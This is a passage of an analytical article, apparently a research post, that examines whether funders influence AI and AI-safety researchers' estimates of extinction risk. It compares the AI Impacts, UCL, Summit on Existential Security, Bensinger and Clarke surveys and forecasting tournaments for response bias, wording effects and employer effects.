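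The survey compares researchers in industry and academia, which is the closest it comes to comparing them by who pays them. Both groups gave a median of 5% on the extinction question. On the question with five outcomes, both gave a median of 5% to "extremely bad", while industry researchers gave slightly more to "extremely good" (12.75% against 10%). This is some evidence that working for a company doesn't have a large effect on researchers' estimates. However, an existing difference between the groups could hide such an effect. For example, people who go into industry might be less worried to begin with, and the work might then make them more worried. "Industry" presumably also includes many firms with no stake in the race to build advanced AI, so the comparison is weak evidence about staff at the leading AI companies.

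Answers differed more by where researchers had studied. Those who took their first degree in Asia had a median of 10% on the extinction question, compared with 5% for those who studied in North America or Europe. They also expected HLMI about 11 years earlier than everyone else. Grace suggests that people who studied in the United States are more likely to recognise AI Impacts and its links to the AI safety community. If contact with that community were the main source of high estimates, we would expect people who studied in the United States to give higher estimates, but they don't. This is weak evidence, because many people who studied in Asia now work elsewhere. The regional difference also disappears on the five-outcome question, where the median for "extremely bad" was 5% everywhere.

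Senior researchers might feel less pressure from funders, since they have more options. Overall, 58% of respondents gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome, compared with 56% of those with more than 10,000 citations and 48% of those with 20 or more years in their field. The second difference might be worth pursuing, but it may reflect exposure to arguments about extinction rather than independence from funders, since people who started work before 2003 formed their views of AI long before those arguments became common. Seniority had no significant effect on HLMI dates, but that test used only about 200 people and could easily have missed a moderate effect.

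The most relevant comparison is by how much respondents had already thought about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. The median answer to the extinction question was 9% among those who had thought about them "a lot" or "a great deal", and 5% among those who had thought about them "a little" or "very little". "A lot" meant having thought enough to have one's own views, and "very little" meant not being able to remember thinking about the subject.

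Grace and colleagues warn that people may think about the subject because they are concerned, so the gap doesn't show that thinking about it raises estimates. Persuasion, self-selection and shared exposure could each produce a gap in this direction. The gap is also smaller than some people might expect. If several years of thought raised the typical researcher's estimate from 5% to 9%, that increase would be no larger than the difference between the answers to two versions of the question.

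The paper's appendix has a more dramatic figure, but it should be rechecked before anyone quotes it. In one table, 71% of those who had thought a lot gave an extremely bad outcome more than a 10% chance. In the next, the same group's median for that outcome is 5%. Both can't be true, because if 71% of a group are above 10%, the median must be above 10%. The two tables also disagree about extremely good outcomes, and the January 2024 preprint has the same conflict. The anonymised answers are public, and *Reanalyzing the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, a post about new work by Tom Adamczewski, announces open-source code for analysing them, so somebody could settle this fairly quickly.

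The sample includes some safety researchers. Participants who agreed to be thanked by name in the paper include Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, and Neel Nanda, who works on understanding the inner workings of AI models. Grace adds that people in the safety community are often enthusiastic about the survey, and that a few wrote to check that their colleagues had been invited. But only 10.3% of respondents said they had thought "a great deal" about the social impacts of very advanced AI, which puts a rough upper limit on safety researchers' share of the sample. The median is still 5% when everyone who had thought about these impacts even moderately is left out, so safety researchers don't account for it, though they may raise the mean.

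Surveys get very different results when people join them because they care about the topic. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that organisers asked the audience of an event at Harvard an adapted version of the extinction question. Before the event, the audience's median answer was in the 40–60% range and their mean was 50.5%. The organisers offered ranges to choose from and asked two years after the researcher survey, following a lot of AI progress, so self-selection may not explain the whole difference. Still, attending an event takes much less commitment than choosing a career, and this audience's median was about ten times the researchers'.

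### The people who didn't answer

About 85% of the people AI Impacts contacted didn't take part. Scientific American spoke to two of them. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, generally ignores requests for work from strangers, and suspected that the survey would attract junior people and those "keen to have their voices heard". Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions and declined because he disliked many of them. If many others declined for the same reason, the survey would be missing sceptics who dislike its questions.

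On the five-outcome question, 58% of respondents gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome. If fewer than about 49% of the people who didn't answer would have done the same, the median for everyone contacted would fall below 5%. So with a gap of about nine percentage points between the two groups, the typical researcher would no longer put the risk at 5% or more. The median might fall only to 3% or 4%, however, and bringing it close to zero would take a far bigger gap.

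Grace thinks large distortions are unlikely, partly because 95% of those who answered at least one question reached the end, and on average 96% of the people who saw a question answered it. If questions about extinction drove sceptics away, more of them should have left partway through. However, 492 people opened the survey and left without answering anything, and they could have seen the first three pages of questions.

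In 2022, Grace also sent invitations under different names and logos, including those of Oxford, AI Impacts and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which is known for its warnings about AI. The response rate before reminders was 8–9% with every combination of logos. This wasn't a careful experiment, because other parts of the invitation varied too, but if researchers had been much more willing to respond to one camp, the rates would probably have differed noticeably.

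The 2024 survey included a link for people to explain why they were declining. Only twelve did, and two of them mentioned consequences they expected from this kind of research, such as long-term risks getting attention at the expense of "systemic problems". Grace says that an informal poll like this might suggest that 10% of non-respondents stay away because of their opinions, but doubts that the true share is so high. If 10% did stay away for that reason and would all have answered below 5%, and the other non-respondents resemble the people who took part, then about 53% of everyone contacted would give at least 5%, so the median would still be at least 5%.

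Grace's strongest evidence is that people who had hardly thought about the subject also gave a median estimate of 5%. This answers the suspicion that worried researchers were especially likely to respond. It is weaker evidence about whether dismissive researchers avoided the survey, since someone can find the topic silly without giving it much thought.

Grace and colleagues also looked up public information on 369 respondents and 589 non-respondents. People in industry were 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents, and women 66% as common. Researchers with at least 1,000 citations responded at 69% of the average rate, and people in Asia at 84%. The shortage of people in Asia probably makes the survey results less alarming, because researchers who studied there gave more alarming answers. The shortage of industry researchers matters more for questions about funding, because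 the survey has the least information about researchers paid by companies.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* notes that surveys of this kind may overrepresent researchers who are optimistic about the field's potential. Even a perfect response rate would not remove this selection effect, because people who expect AI to achieve little are less likely to work on it. General machine learning researchers are a useful comparison group for grantees, but they also chose their field.

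### Who paid for the baseline

Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund paid for the survey, according to the version published in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* in October 2025. The preprint names only Open Philanthropy. Techdirt's hostile article *Like The Social Dilemma Did, The AI Dilemma Seeks To Mislead You* lists other backers of AI Impacts, including Effective Altruism Funds. It also says that the FTX Future Fund, the charitable arm of a cryptocurrency exchange that later collapsed, pledged up to $250,000 in June 2022 for rerunning the 2016 survey.

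Grace and colleagues thank many people for help with the research, including Carlsmith, Cotra and Berger, who all worked for the funder at the time. The paper doesn't specify what the three did. A comparison between grantees and this survey would use a baseline that the funder paid for and that its staff may have advised on.

This is unlikely to have put pressure on respondents, because they answered anonymously and $50 would change few people's views on extinction. Any influence from the funder would have come through the choice of questions. Dietterich complained to Scientific American that many of them took "the AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective", and that some were premised on HLMI being built. The five-outcome question does have that premise, but the three extinction questions don't, and their medians are at least as high.

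Tim van Erven, a machine learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam who regretted taking part in the survey, objected that it asks about extinction without saying how that would happen. One version of the question names a mechanism, loss of control, and that version got the highest estimates. A more specific question might therefore not have produced lower estimates.

Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communications researcher who studies how effective altruists campaign on AI, made the broader criticism that some people in AI are uncomfortable with a focus on existential risk that they think comes at the expense of other issues. Grace replied that at least one survey ought to ask about existential risk. Half of the respondents rated everyday dangers, such as misinformation and inequality, before any question mentioned extinction.

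AI Impacts has been accused of wanting to please its donors. Grace answers that money for this kind of work has been easy to find, so there is little reason to do anything dishonourable for it. Much of the money raised for the survey also went to paying respondents, to reduce bias. Grace argues that it would be strange to spend about $100,000 to remove a bias and then feel obliged to put it back.

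This answers the charge of pressure well, but it doesn't address funder selection. Money may be easy to find because donors who worry about extinction like to fund surveys that ask about it. Even if AI Impacts is completely honest, the donors would still have influenced which numbers exist. Without their money, there might be no well-known figure for how likely AI researchers think extinction is, and there might be more surveys about privacy or jobs.

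AI Impacts did publish results that such donors might not like. When it asked how much of people's concern about future AI risks comes from misunderstanding AI research, 55% of respondents chose "to a large extent" or "almost entirely". The mean probability that respondents gave to an extremely bad outcome also fell from 14% in 2022 to 9% in 2023.

The series offers a rough check on whether the funder has changed the opinions of the whole field, as drug companies did in cardiology. The median probability of an extremely bad outcome was 5% in 2016, when the funder had only just started paying for AI safety work, and it was still 5% in 2022 and 2023. The share of researchers who thought society should give AI safety research more priority rose from 49% to 68% and then 70%. If the funder has influenced general researchers, it has apparently changed their views on what deserves research more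 than their estimates of the danger. AI progress and press coverage could explain the rise equally well.

### Surveys by other groups

Grace and colleagues mention several other teams' surveys, which mostly suggest similar or somewhat lower levels of concern. In 2019, Zhang and colleagues asked authors from two of the same conferences the five-outcome question, and the median for "extremely bad" was 2%. In a 2022 survey by Michael and colleagues, 36% of language-processing researchers agreed that AI could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. In 2023, the polling firm Generation Lab asked 216 computer science professors where "we will land with AI in the end", and 17% were pessimistic.

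The sharpest contrast comes from a survey by O'Donovan and colleagues at University College London (UCL). Karanam's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* describes one part of it. The team surveyed more than 4,000 researchers from universities, industry and government in over 90 countries. They included the open-ended question "What worries you most about AI?" The team tried sorting the answers automatically but preferred to do it by hand, and Karanam read most of the 3,718 replies.

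Only 3.4% of the answers mentioned existential risk. Malicious use was mentioned most often (10.6%), followed by misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and the impact on jobs (7.1%). The share naming existential risk was about the same in industry as in universities. The AI Impacts survey also found no difference between the two groups.

Karanam presents this as a corrective to media hype about extinction. However, the 3.4% counts only answers classed as existential risk. Separate categories cover alignment and control, meaning whether AI systems act on human values and stay under human control (4.0%), disempowerment (1.0%), and superintelligent or sentient systems (2.0%). These shares can't simply be added, because some answers fall into several categories and the full list sums to about 137%. Existential risk and alignment together account for between 4% and 7.4% of answers.

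Sorting by hand also involves judgement, as Karanam acknowledges. Karanam did most of the sorting, and describes existential risk as having grown out of "a niche, Silicon Valley ideology", which suggests a lack of neutrality about the topic. Karanam's views are as much a reason to examine these categories closely as a funder's views are to examine AI Impacts' questions.

According to AI Impacts, the UCL survey had a response rate of only 4% and seems to have excluded about 20% of completed surveys. Grace also couldn't find any attempt to measure whether non-respondents thought differently. Grace wrote the rival AI Impacts survey, but a response rate that low makes the UCL sample even harder to interpret than hers.

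The two surveys are compatible because they measure different things. Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 5% chance that AI causes human extinction and a 95% chance that it fills the internet with misinformation. When AI Impacts asks for the probability of extinction, she answers 5%. When UCL asks what worries her most, she may well answer "misinformation", since it is nearly certain and already happening. The AI Impacts respondents showed a similar pattern. Most gave extinction-level outcomes at least a 5% chance, and 86% thought false information deserved substantial or extreme concern.

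An open question records what is on people's minds, so it misses a risk that they take seriously but rank third. Asking for a probability gets a number from everybody, including people who had never considered the subject, and some of those numbers may mean little more than "unlikely, but I can't rule it out".

The two methods could work well together for studying the funder's influence. Asking for a probability shows how close a grantee is to the funder's figure, while an open question shows whether the grantee shares the funder's priorities without being prompted. A researcher who has learned to say "10%" in front of funders, but who worries mainly about surveillance, would appear to share the funder's view when asked for a probability but not when asked an open question.

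Comparing the surveys can't isolate the effect of the sponsor. Donors who worry about extinction funded one set of results, but Karanam doesn't say who funded the UCL survey, and the teams also used different questions and invited different people. To isolate the sponsor's effect, somebody would have to send the same questionnaire to two random halves of one mailing list, naming a different funder to each half.

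## Surveys of AI safety researchers

The typical machine learning researcher in the 2023 survey put the risk from AI at about 5%. People who work on AI safety give higher estimates. The most recent come from the Summit on Existential Security, an invitation-only meeting for people who try to prevent human extinction and similar disasters. In February 2026, before the meeting, its organisers asked attendees for the probability of "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100". Among the 59 people who agreed to share their answers publicly, the median was 25% and the mean was 34%.

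Attendees' answers ranged from 5% to 95%, with a standard deviation of 24 percentage points. The middle half fell between 14% and 50%, and nine people gave 70% or more. The most common answers were between 20% and 29%, whereas we would expect a cluster just above 10% if attendees had been repeating Carlsmith's "more than 10%". However, Carlsmith's figure was nearly four years old by then, so the comparison doesn't show how far attendees were from what the funder's staff believed in 2026.

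The question also doesn't mention AI, so the 25% is an estimate of the risk from all causes. One respondent, for example, thought full extinction would be fairly hard to bring about, and put most of their probability on indirect effects of new technology, such as a nuclear war after civilisation collapses. AI probably still accounts for most of the estimated risk in this group.

Respondents also disagreed about what "disempowerment" means. One put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, which they thought might not be bad. In the online discussion of the results, Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, put the chance of an AI takeover within ten years at about 35%. Shlegeris also mostly agreed with a colleague, Ryan Greenblatt, who thinks a takeover would have about a 25% chance of causing literal extinction. Multiplying the two gives about 9%, so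 Shlegeris's answer to a survey could be 35% or 9%, depending on whether it asked about takeover or extinction. Redwood is one of the funder's larger grantees, and 35% is far above Carlsmith's figure, so at least one prominent grantee is willing to disagree with that figure in public.

For timelines, the organisers defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that could fully automate more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy, better and more cheaply than people. The median respondent gave a 50% chance of this by 2033. The middle half of the dates ran from 2031 to 2036, so attendees agreed much more about when AGI will arrive than about how dangerous it is. Respondents who gave earlier dates tended to give higher risk estimates, but the correlation was weak (−0.25). A study of the funder's influence should therefore test the two estimates separately.

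### Who runs and pays for the Summit

The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), which organises conferences, courses and student groups for the effective altruism movement, runs the Summit. *Summit on Existential Security 2023* (Labenz and Thomson, 2023) describes how CEA chose about 160 guests for an earlier edition. A committee of eight advisers picked some people for their work and for how much they could help other attendees. CEA also asked roughly 25 people to recommend lesser-known contacts. The event was for professionals working on existential risk "directly or indirectly (for example, through grantmaking)". If the 2026 guest list was similar, some of the 59 respondents may work for the funder.

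CEA itself depends on Open Philanthropy, which lists 22 grants to it worth about $108 million in total, including $26 million for general support in 2022 and $23.2 million in May 2024. Some of the others paid for office space and separate projects. As of early 2026, CEA was still legally part of the charity Effective Ventures (Centre for Effective Altruism, *Building sustainable momentum*, 2026). The trustees list the possible loss of major donors among the charity's risks because it relies on Open Philanthropy for most of its funding (Effective Ventures Foundation (UK), *Trustees' Report and Financial Statements for the Year Ended 30 June 2025*, 2025). In *Stewardship*, CEA leaders Robinson and Howie (2025) call Open Philanthropy's role in the movement "dominant" and warn about single points of failure.

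Another donor could have paid for this event. But an organisation that gets most of its money from the funder decided whom to invite. Its choices could act as indirect selection by the funder, bringing attendees' views closer to the funder's even if no attendee felt any pressure.

One commenter on the results complained that CEA had heavily selected the group for agreement with "EA/Constellation/Trajan House" views. Constellation is a shared office for AI safety researchers in Berkeley, and Trajan House is an office in Oxford that CEA runs. The commenter guessed that the people invited represent about 30% of thinking on AI safety and existential risk. The organisers had chosen people partly for their views, told them to read memos by some of the group's most central members, polled them, and then presented the results as what leaders in the field think. The commenter called this "mostly an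 amplification of existing voices".

The organiser accepted that the guest list favoured this cluster and thought this was fair for an event about existential risk, but doubted that the memos had much influence. The organisers had recommended particular memos only at the start, and then ranked the memos by attendees' votes. Many attendees had also probably answered the survey before reading the memos.

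The dispute about the memos matters more for attendees' priorities than for their risk estimates. Several popular memos argued for more work on "AI-enabled human takeover", in which a group of people uses AI to seize lasting power. Of the 59 respondents, 43 wanted more resources for it. The organiser didn't have full data on when each person answered. If the survey software recorded times, comparing early answers with late ones would help settle the dispute.

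Another commenter named five groups outside the cluster: the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the campaigners at PauseAI, academic machine learning researchers, people who study how AI systems interact with each other and with society, and Anthropic. An attendee thought that about two and a half of the five were decently represented. Inviting more academics might well have lowered the median, but inviting more people from MIRI and PauseAI would probably have raised it.

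The published results don't separate attendees by who pays them, and a breakdown would only have detected a large effect. Suppose 30 of the 59 were grantees. With a standard deviation of 24 points, the two groups' means would have to differ by about 12 points for the difference to be statistically significant. The true effect would have to be about 18 points for the survey to have a four-in-five chance of finding a difference that large. If funding had shifted grantees' estimates by 5 or 10 points, the survey would probably have missed it.

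### A survey that recorded employers

An older survey is more useful here because it recorded where many of the respondents worked. In May 2021, Rob Bensinger, who worked at MIRI, sent two questions to about 117 people working on long-term risks from AI, and 44 replied. Both questions asked how likely it is that the future will be drastically less valuable than it could have been. In the "research question", the cause was too little technical AI safety research, and in the "misalignment question", it was AI systems not doing what the people deploying them wanted. The median answers were 20% and 30%, and the means were about 30% and 40%.

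These answers surprised Bensinger, who had worked in the field and talked to its members for years. He had predicted that at least 80% of safety researchers at five leading organisations would give more than 10% on a question like the one about research, but only 11 of the 19 respondents from those organisations did.

Bensinger published every answer in a spreadsheet after removing the names. Of the 44 respondents, 27 gave an employer. These are their answers to the misalignment question:

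| Employer | Replies | Mean | Median | Lowest and highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI | 5 | 80% | 70% | 66%, 98% |
| Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) or UC Berkeley | 2 | 39% | 39% | 15%, 63% |
| The funder | 4 | 35% | 42.5% | 6%, 50% |
| Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), Oxford | 10 | 27% | 15% | 10%, 56% |
| OpenAI | 6 | 21% | 26% | 2%, 30% |
| Not given | 16 | 45% | 35% | 3%, 95% |

The last row leaves out one person who gave a range of 10% to 90% instead of a single number. Bensinger also sent the survey to DeepMind, but no respondent named it as their employer.

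These groups are so small that omitting one person's answer of 6% would raise the funder's mean from 35% to 45%. The table is still useful because everyone answered the same question in the same month, whereas differences in wording and date undermine most other comparisons.

### Do the answers follow the funder or the employer?

By 2021, the funder had given large grants to MIRI, FHI and CHAI. MIRI received a two-year grant of about $7.7 million in 2020, and CHAI started in 2016 with the funder's support. OpenAI is harder to classify because the funder gave it $30 million in 2017, but by 2021 it was a company with far more money from investors such as Microsoft. The simplest way to sort the respondents is therefore to count those at MIRI, FHI and CHAI as grantees and those at OpenAI as company researchers, and to count the funder's own staff separately.

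The 17 grantees have a median estimate of 50%, compared with 26% for the six OpenAI researchers. Most of this difference comes from the five grantees at MIRI, so it is weak evidence that the funder's money makes people more worried. Without those five, the grantees' median drops to 15%, below OpenAI's, and their mean falls from 44% to 29%, still above OpenAI's 21%.

MIRI's answers were unusually high. Its lowest answer was 66%, while the highest from anyone who named a different employer was 63%. If employers had nothing to do with people's answers, the chance of the five highest answers all coming from MIRI would be about 1 in 81,000. One forum user had predicted before seeing the results that people at MIRI would give much higher estimates than everyone else, so the pattern wasn't only noticed afterwards.

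The funder's money is a poor explanation for MIRI's higher mean. MIRI began in 2000, fifteen years before the funder started paying for AI safety work, and Yudkowsky, one of its founders, was warning about AI long before the funder existed. FHI also took the funder's money, and its mean was 53 points lower. MIRI was also becoming less dependent on the funder. In the same month as the survey, it announced its largest donation to date, about $15.6 million from an anonymous cryptocurrency holder.

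Grantees' answers were further than OpenAI researchers' from the funder's staff average of 35%. The average distance was 27 points for grantees, or 20 without MIRI, and 15 for OpenAI researchers. If grantees had drifted towards the funder's view, their answers would be expected to be the closer of the two. This is weak evidence against drift because only four people represent the funder, and other differences between the organisations could hide a modest effect.

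The four also disagreed. On the research question, they answered 5%, 15%, 20% and 25%. On the misalignment question, one answered 6%, one 35% and two 50%. Carlsmith's published estimate that year was about 5%, so only one of the four was close to it. One of the two who answered 50% said they were counting futures in which human preferences are too inconsistent for any clear success to have been possible, which is not what most people mean by an AI disaster. A grantee in 2021 would have had trouble telling which estimate would please the funder.

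The employer seems to matter much more than the funder, but the reason is unclear. MIRI may hire people who already agree with it, or persuade them once they arrive. Its staff might also feel pressure from colleagues to give high numbers. Since the form collected respondents' names and a MIRI employee ran the survey, this pressure could have affected their answers. Funders can also influence estimates through selection, persuasion and pressure.

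Six of the 16 respondents who didn't name an employer answered 60% or more on the misalignment question, compared with one of the 22 who named an employer other than MIRI. Perhaps people with alarming views at other organisations didn't want to be identifiable, which would suggest some kind of pressure. A more mundane explanation is that some of the 16 worked at MIRI, since 17 people there received the survey and only five respondents named it as their employer. The spreadsheet has no data that would distinguish between these explanations.

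### A similar survey with much lower answers

Nine months earlier, in August 2020, Clarke, Carlier and Schuett had surveyed many of the same organisations for *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* (2021). They sent questions to 135 researchers in AI safety and governance and received 75 replies. Clarke later reported a median estimate of 10% for an existential catastrophe due to AI, and a mean of 23%. For a catastrophe within 50 years, the median was 5% and the mean 12%.

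These estimates were lower than Bensinger's, but they should have been higher because the question covered more. It included deliberate misuse of AI, wars that AI makes worse, and even disasters that better use of AI could have prevented, such as a nuclear war that a well-designed AI system would have stopped. Many respondents may not have noticed that last category.

One likely reason for the difference is that a larger share of Bensinger's respondents worked at MIRI. Of the 27 people who named an employer in his survey, 5 worked there (19%), compared with 1 of 43 in the earlier survey (2%). The 27 gave a mean estimate of 37% on the misalignment question. If MIRI's share had been 2%, their mean would have been about 29%, so MIRI's larger share explains over half of the gap between 37% and 23%.

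The responses from MIRI explain much less of the gap between the medians. Removing them only lowers the median of those who named an employer from 30% to 26%. Some of the people who left the employer blank may also have worked at MIRI. But removing the six of them who answered 60% or more, along with the five respondents known to be from MIRI, still leaves an overall median of 21%, about twice the 10% in the earlier survey.

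The answer scales may explain some of the rest. Bensinger let people write any number, while Clarke and colleagues offered a list of 33 options from 0.0001% to 100%. Fourteen were below 10%, and only two were above 90%. The middle option was 20%, so someone who vaguely felt the risk was "middling" might have chosen a number well below 50%. Bensinger argued that a list like this makes low answers look more normal. Karger's experiment with college graduates, which also used examples of unlikely events, found that the format of a question can change answers far more than this.

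The two surveys also reached different people. The earlier one was meant for people who had formed their own views about the risk, and it included several organisations that also work on other risks, such as the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge. Bensinger included OpenAI and DeepMind. Respondents who had followed the forum argument that led to Bensinger's survey might have moved towards the high numbers in that argument, or might have wanted to agree with an organiser known for high estimates.

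Two surveys of the same small field, less than a year apart, had medians of 10% and 30%. Both teams surveyed a mixture of the funder's grantees and safety researchers outside its network, and both invited the funder's own staff. A 20-point difference between grantees and other safety researchers would therefore not be enough to show that the funder had influenced their estimates.

Clarke and colleagues also asked respondents to assume that AI causes a disaster, and to divide 100% between five scenarios and "other" according to how likely each was. The five scenarios had median probabilities between 10% and 12.5%, but individuals disagreed. For every scenario, at least one person gave 70% or more, while 96% of respondents gave 10% or less to at least one scenario. Two people who both put the risk of an AI disaster at 10% may therefore be worried about different things. The description of deliberate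 misuse referred readers to an article by Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, but respondents didn't rate this scenario as noticeably more likely than the others.

Most respondents (69%) said that since their first year in the field, they had lowered their estimate for the scenario named after Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, in which a single hostile system quickly takes over the world. The book had introduced many people to the subject, and this was its best-known scenario. Respondents were relying on memory, and some may have lowered this estimate only because other disasters began to seem likelier to happen first. Still, reading the same book evidently hadn't fixed their opinions permanently.

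### Do people say less in public?

Nobody has tested for pressure by collecting both public and anonymous estimates from the same grantees, but the discussion of Bensinger's survey includes some weaker evidence.

Bensinger expected safety researchers' anonymous estimates to be higher than the ones they publish. Someone who says in public that disaster is likely sounds more like a crank and less like a sober scientist than someone who says the risk is small but worth worrying about. People may also worry about causing a panic. One commenter remembered feeling uneasy about entering 65% in the 2020 survey when reputable colleagues might say 10%, even though the survey seemed anonymous. The commenter also noticed giving lower probabilities of powerful AI arriving soon to people who might be put off by high ones.

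Another commenter compared Bensinger's results with about fifteen earlier estimates, most of them published by named individuals, and found that Bensinger's were roughly the fourth highest. This fits the idea that people tone down their public estimates. But three earlier anonymous surveys, including the one from 2020, also produced lower numbers than Bensinger's, so anonymity alone can't explain why his were higher.

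These people describe pressure from colleagues and the public, not from a funder, to give lower estimates. The same pressure would affect the funder's staff. If Carlsmith's colleagues thought the risk was higher than the published 5%, as the four anonymous answers may indicate, grantees who talked to them privately might have moved towards that higher estimate. A study that used only the funder's publications as its benchmark would then compare grantees' estimates with the wrong number.

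### General and safety researchers side by side

This table puts the safety surveys next to the general survey by Grace and colleagues. The last column is the median probability.

| Date | Who answered | Probability of | Answers | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | General machine learning researchers | AI advances causing extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% |
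| October 2023 | General machine learning researchers | The same, within 100 years | 655 | 5% |
| August 2020 | Safety and governance researchers (Clarke and colleagues) | An existential catastrophe due to AI, at any time | 75 | 10% |
| May 2021 | Safety and strategy researchers (Bensinger) | A drastically worse future because of too little technical safety research | 43 | 20% |
| May 2021 | Safety and strategy researchers (Bensinger) | A drastically worse future because AI doesn't do what its deployers wanted | 43 | 30% |
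| February 2026 | Summit attendees | Extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100, from any cause | 59 | 25% |

The first and third rows are the fairest comparison, since both questions are about permanent disasters caused by AI and neither sets a deadline. Safety researchers' median is 10%, twice the general researchers' 5%, but almost the same as the 9% among general researchers who had thought a lot about the social effects of very advanced AI. This suggests that whatever makes safety researchers more worried also affects people who think about the subject without working on it. However, the surveys were three years apart, and the earlier one's broader definition should have raised its median. The general researchers' 5% is fairly solid, since AI Impacts calculated that it would hold even if the least worried respondents had been the ones who dropped out.

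The Summit's 25% is best compared with the second row, which has a similar deadline. Wording alone is unlikely to explain a gap as large as 20 points. The gap also reflects more than two years of AI progress, risks from other causes, and guests who had chosen to work on existential risk, so it can't be used to estimate the effect of funding, or even of working in AI safety.

Bensinger's two rows are useful for comparing employers, but they shouldn't be compared with the other rows. A future can be "drastically less" valuable than it might have been even if nobody dies, and one respondent complained that the phrase could describe a future far better than the present.

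Timelines are even harder to compare because definitions of AGI vary. The Summit's median estimate for AGI was 2033. Its definition ignores whether employers adopt the technology and is closest to full automation of labor (FAOL), which general researchers expected in 2116, 83 years later. They expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) in 2047, so using that measure instead reduces the gap to 14 years. Other surveys use definitions that match neither. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) defines AGI as AI that is better than the best human scientists at scientific and technical research. Such an AI might arrive long before robots can do manual work such as cutting hair.

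The Summit's definition leaves out the last 10% of jobs, which may also make a big difference, since a respondent who thinks a few jobs will never be automated could still expect the other 90% to be automatable soon. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, general researchers also moved their HLMI date 13 years earlier. Another shift of that size by February 2026 would have nearly closed the 14-year gap. Safety researchers probably expect powerful AI sooner, but we can't tell from these surveys how much sooner.

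### Nobody has matched estimates to grants

As of early December 2026, no published study appears to link individual researchers' estimates to records of who paid them. The closest substitute is the employer column in Bensinger's spreadsheet, which covers 27 people and is more than five years old.

Much of the information needed for this comparison exists, but different people hold it. Bensinger had the names behind many of the 2021 answers. Clarke and colleagues published a shortened version of their results and offered the full version to people who explained why they wanted it. CEA knows who attended the Summit. The funder publishes many of its grants, but usually under the name of an organisation, so a researcher would also need to know when each person worked there and which grant paid for their job.

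Respondents would have to agree to this use of their answers, and some might reasonably refuse, because in a field this small an employer, a job type and an unusual estimate could identify someone. Researchers who disagree with their funder and worry about being found out would be the most likely to refuse, and their answers would be the most informative.

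## Forecasting panels and their track records

In a forecasting panel, several groups answer the same questions at the same time, which removes the differences in wording and timing that make separate surveys hard to compare. They also answer questions about events a year or two away, so readers can later check who was right.

Some panels include *superforecasters*, people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts across a range of subjects. Their careers don't depend on AI safety, so giving a low risk estimate, such as 0.1%, doesn't threaten their jobs. They may have other biases, though. Many earned their reputations on short-range questions about world politics, where predicting little change is usually right.

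### The 2022 tournament

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies how to improve forecasting, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. It recruited 80 superforecasters and 89 experts in AI, nuclear war, biology, climate or existential risk in general. Forecasting closed a month before ChatGPT came out, so the forecasts predate the current AI boom.

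*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), which Matt Clancy wrote for Open Philanthropy, describes the stages. Participants first forecast alone, then debated in separate groups of superforecasters and experts. Finally, the organisers merged each group of superforecasters with a group of experts for another round of debate and revision.

Rewarding accuracy about the year 2100 is hard because the outcomes won't be known for decades. For questions with answers by 2030, the organisers rewarded accurate forecasts. For more distant questions, they rewarded people for predicting the other participants' answers. They also rewarded written arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate, which gave participants a reason to share their best arguments.

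The median superforecaster gave a 0.38% chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100. The median AI expert gave 3%, and the median expert on existential risk in general gave 4.75%, more than twelve times the superforecasters' figure. For extinction from all causes, the medians were 1% for superforecasters and 6% for experts, according to the institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. Their estimates for a catastrophe short of extinction were proportionally closer, at 9% for superforecasters and 20% for experts.

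These numbers cover only extinction, which the organisers defined as fewer than 5,000 people surviving. The AI Impacts survey also counts futures in which humanity survives but machines permanently disempower it. The AI experts' 3% is therefore compatible with the 5% that general researchers gave a year later.

Self-selection and shared exposure could easily make the experts this much more worried than the superforecasters, even if funding had no effect. The experts had chosen to work on these risks, and according to the tournament's full report, about 42% of them had been to an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. The tournament did not compare experts by who paid them.

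Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that months of argument did not materially change either side's views. They suspect that participants looked for evidence to confirm what they already believed, especially on distant questions where nobody would ever prove them wrong. The participants most worried about AI gave extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run, and they overestimated how worried everyone else was.

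If four months of paid debate hardly moves people, a funder's reports may not move them much either, although the participants mostly had settled views and a student on a first fellowship may be easier to persuade. The overestimates also matter for pressure, because a grantee who wants to please a funder can only aim at what she thinks the funder believes, and she may be wrong. A study of pressure should therefore ask grantees to guess the funder's estimate as well as give their own.

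The same project included the wording experiment in which college graduates' estimates fell by nearly six orders of magnitude. A fall of six orders would turn 2% into 1 in 50 million. Wording alone can't explain the gap between superforecasters and experts, because both groups saw the same questions. But it could have widened the gap if superforecasters are more used to small probabilities and more willing to write 0.38% where someone else would write 5%. The size of each group's estimates is therefore more doubtful than which group gave the higher ones.

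### The current panel

The Forecasting Research Institute now runs a monthly survey called the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). Its members are AI scientists, people from industry, policy researchers, economists and superforecasters, and members of the public also answer. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the eighth wave, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026.

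For that wave, AGI meant a commercially available system that meets two conditions:

- In every mainly non-physical occupation, it outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks.
- It costs no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour.

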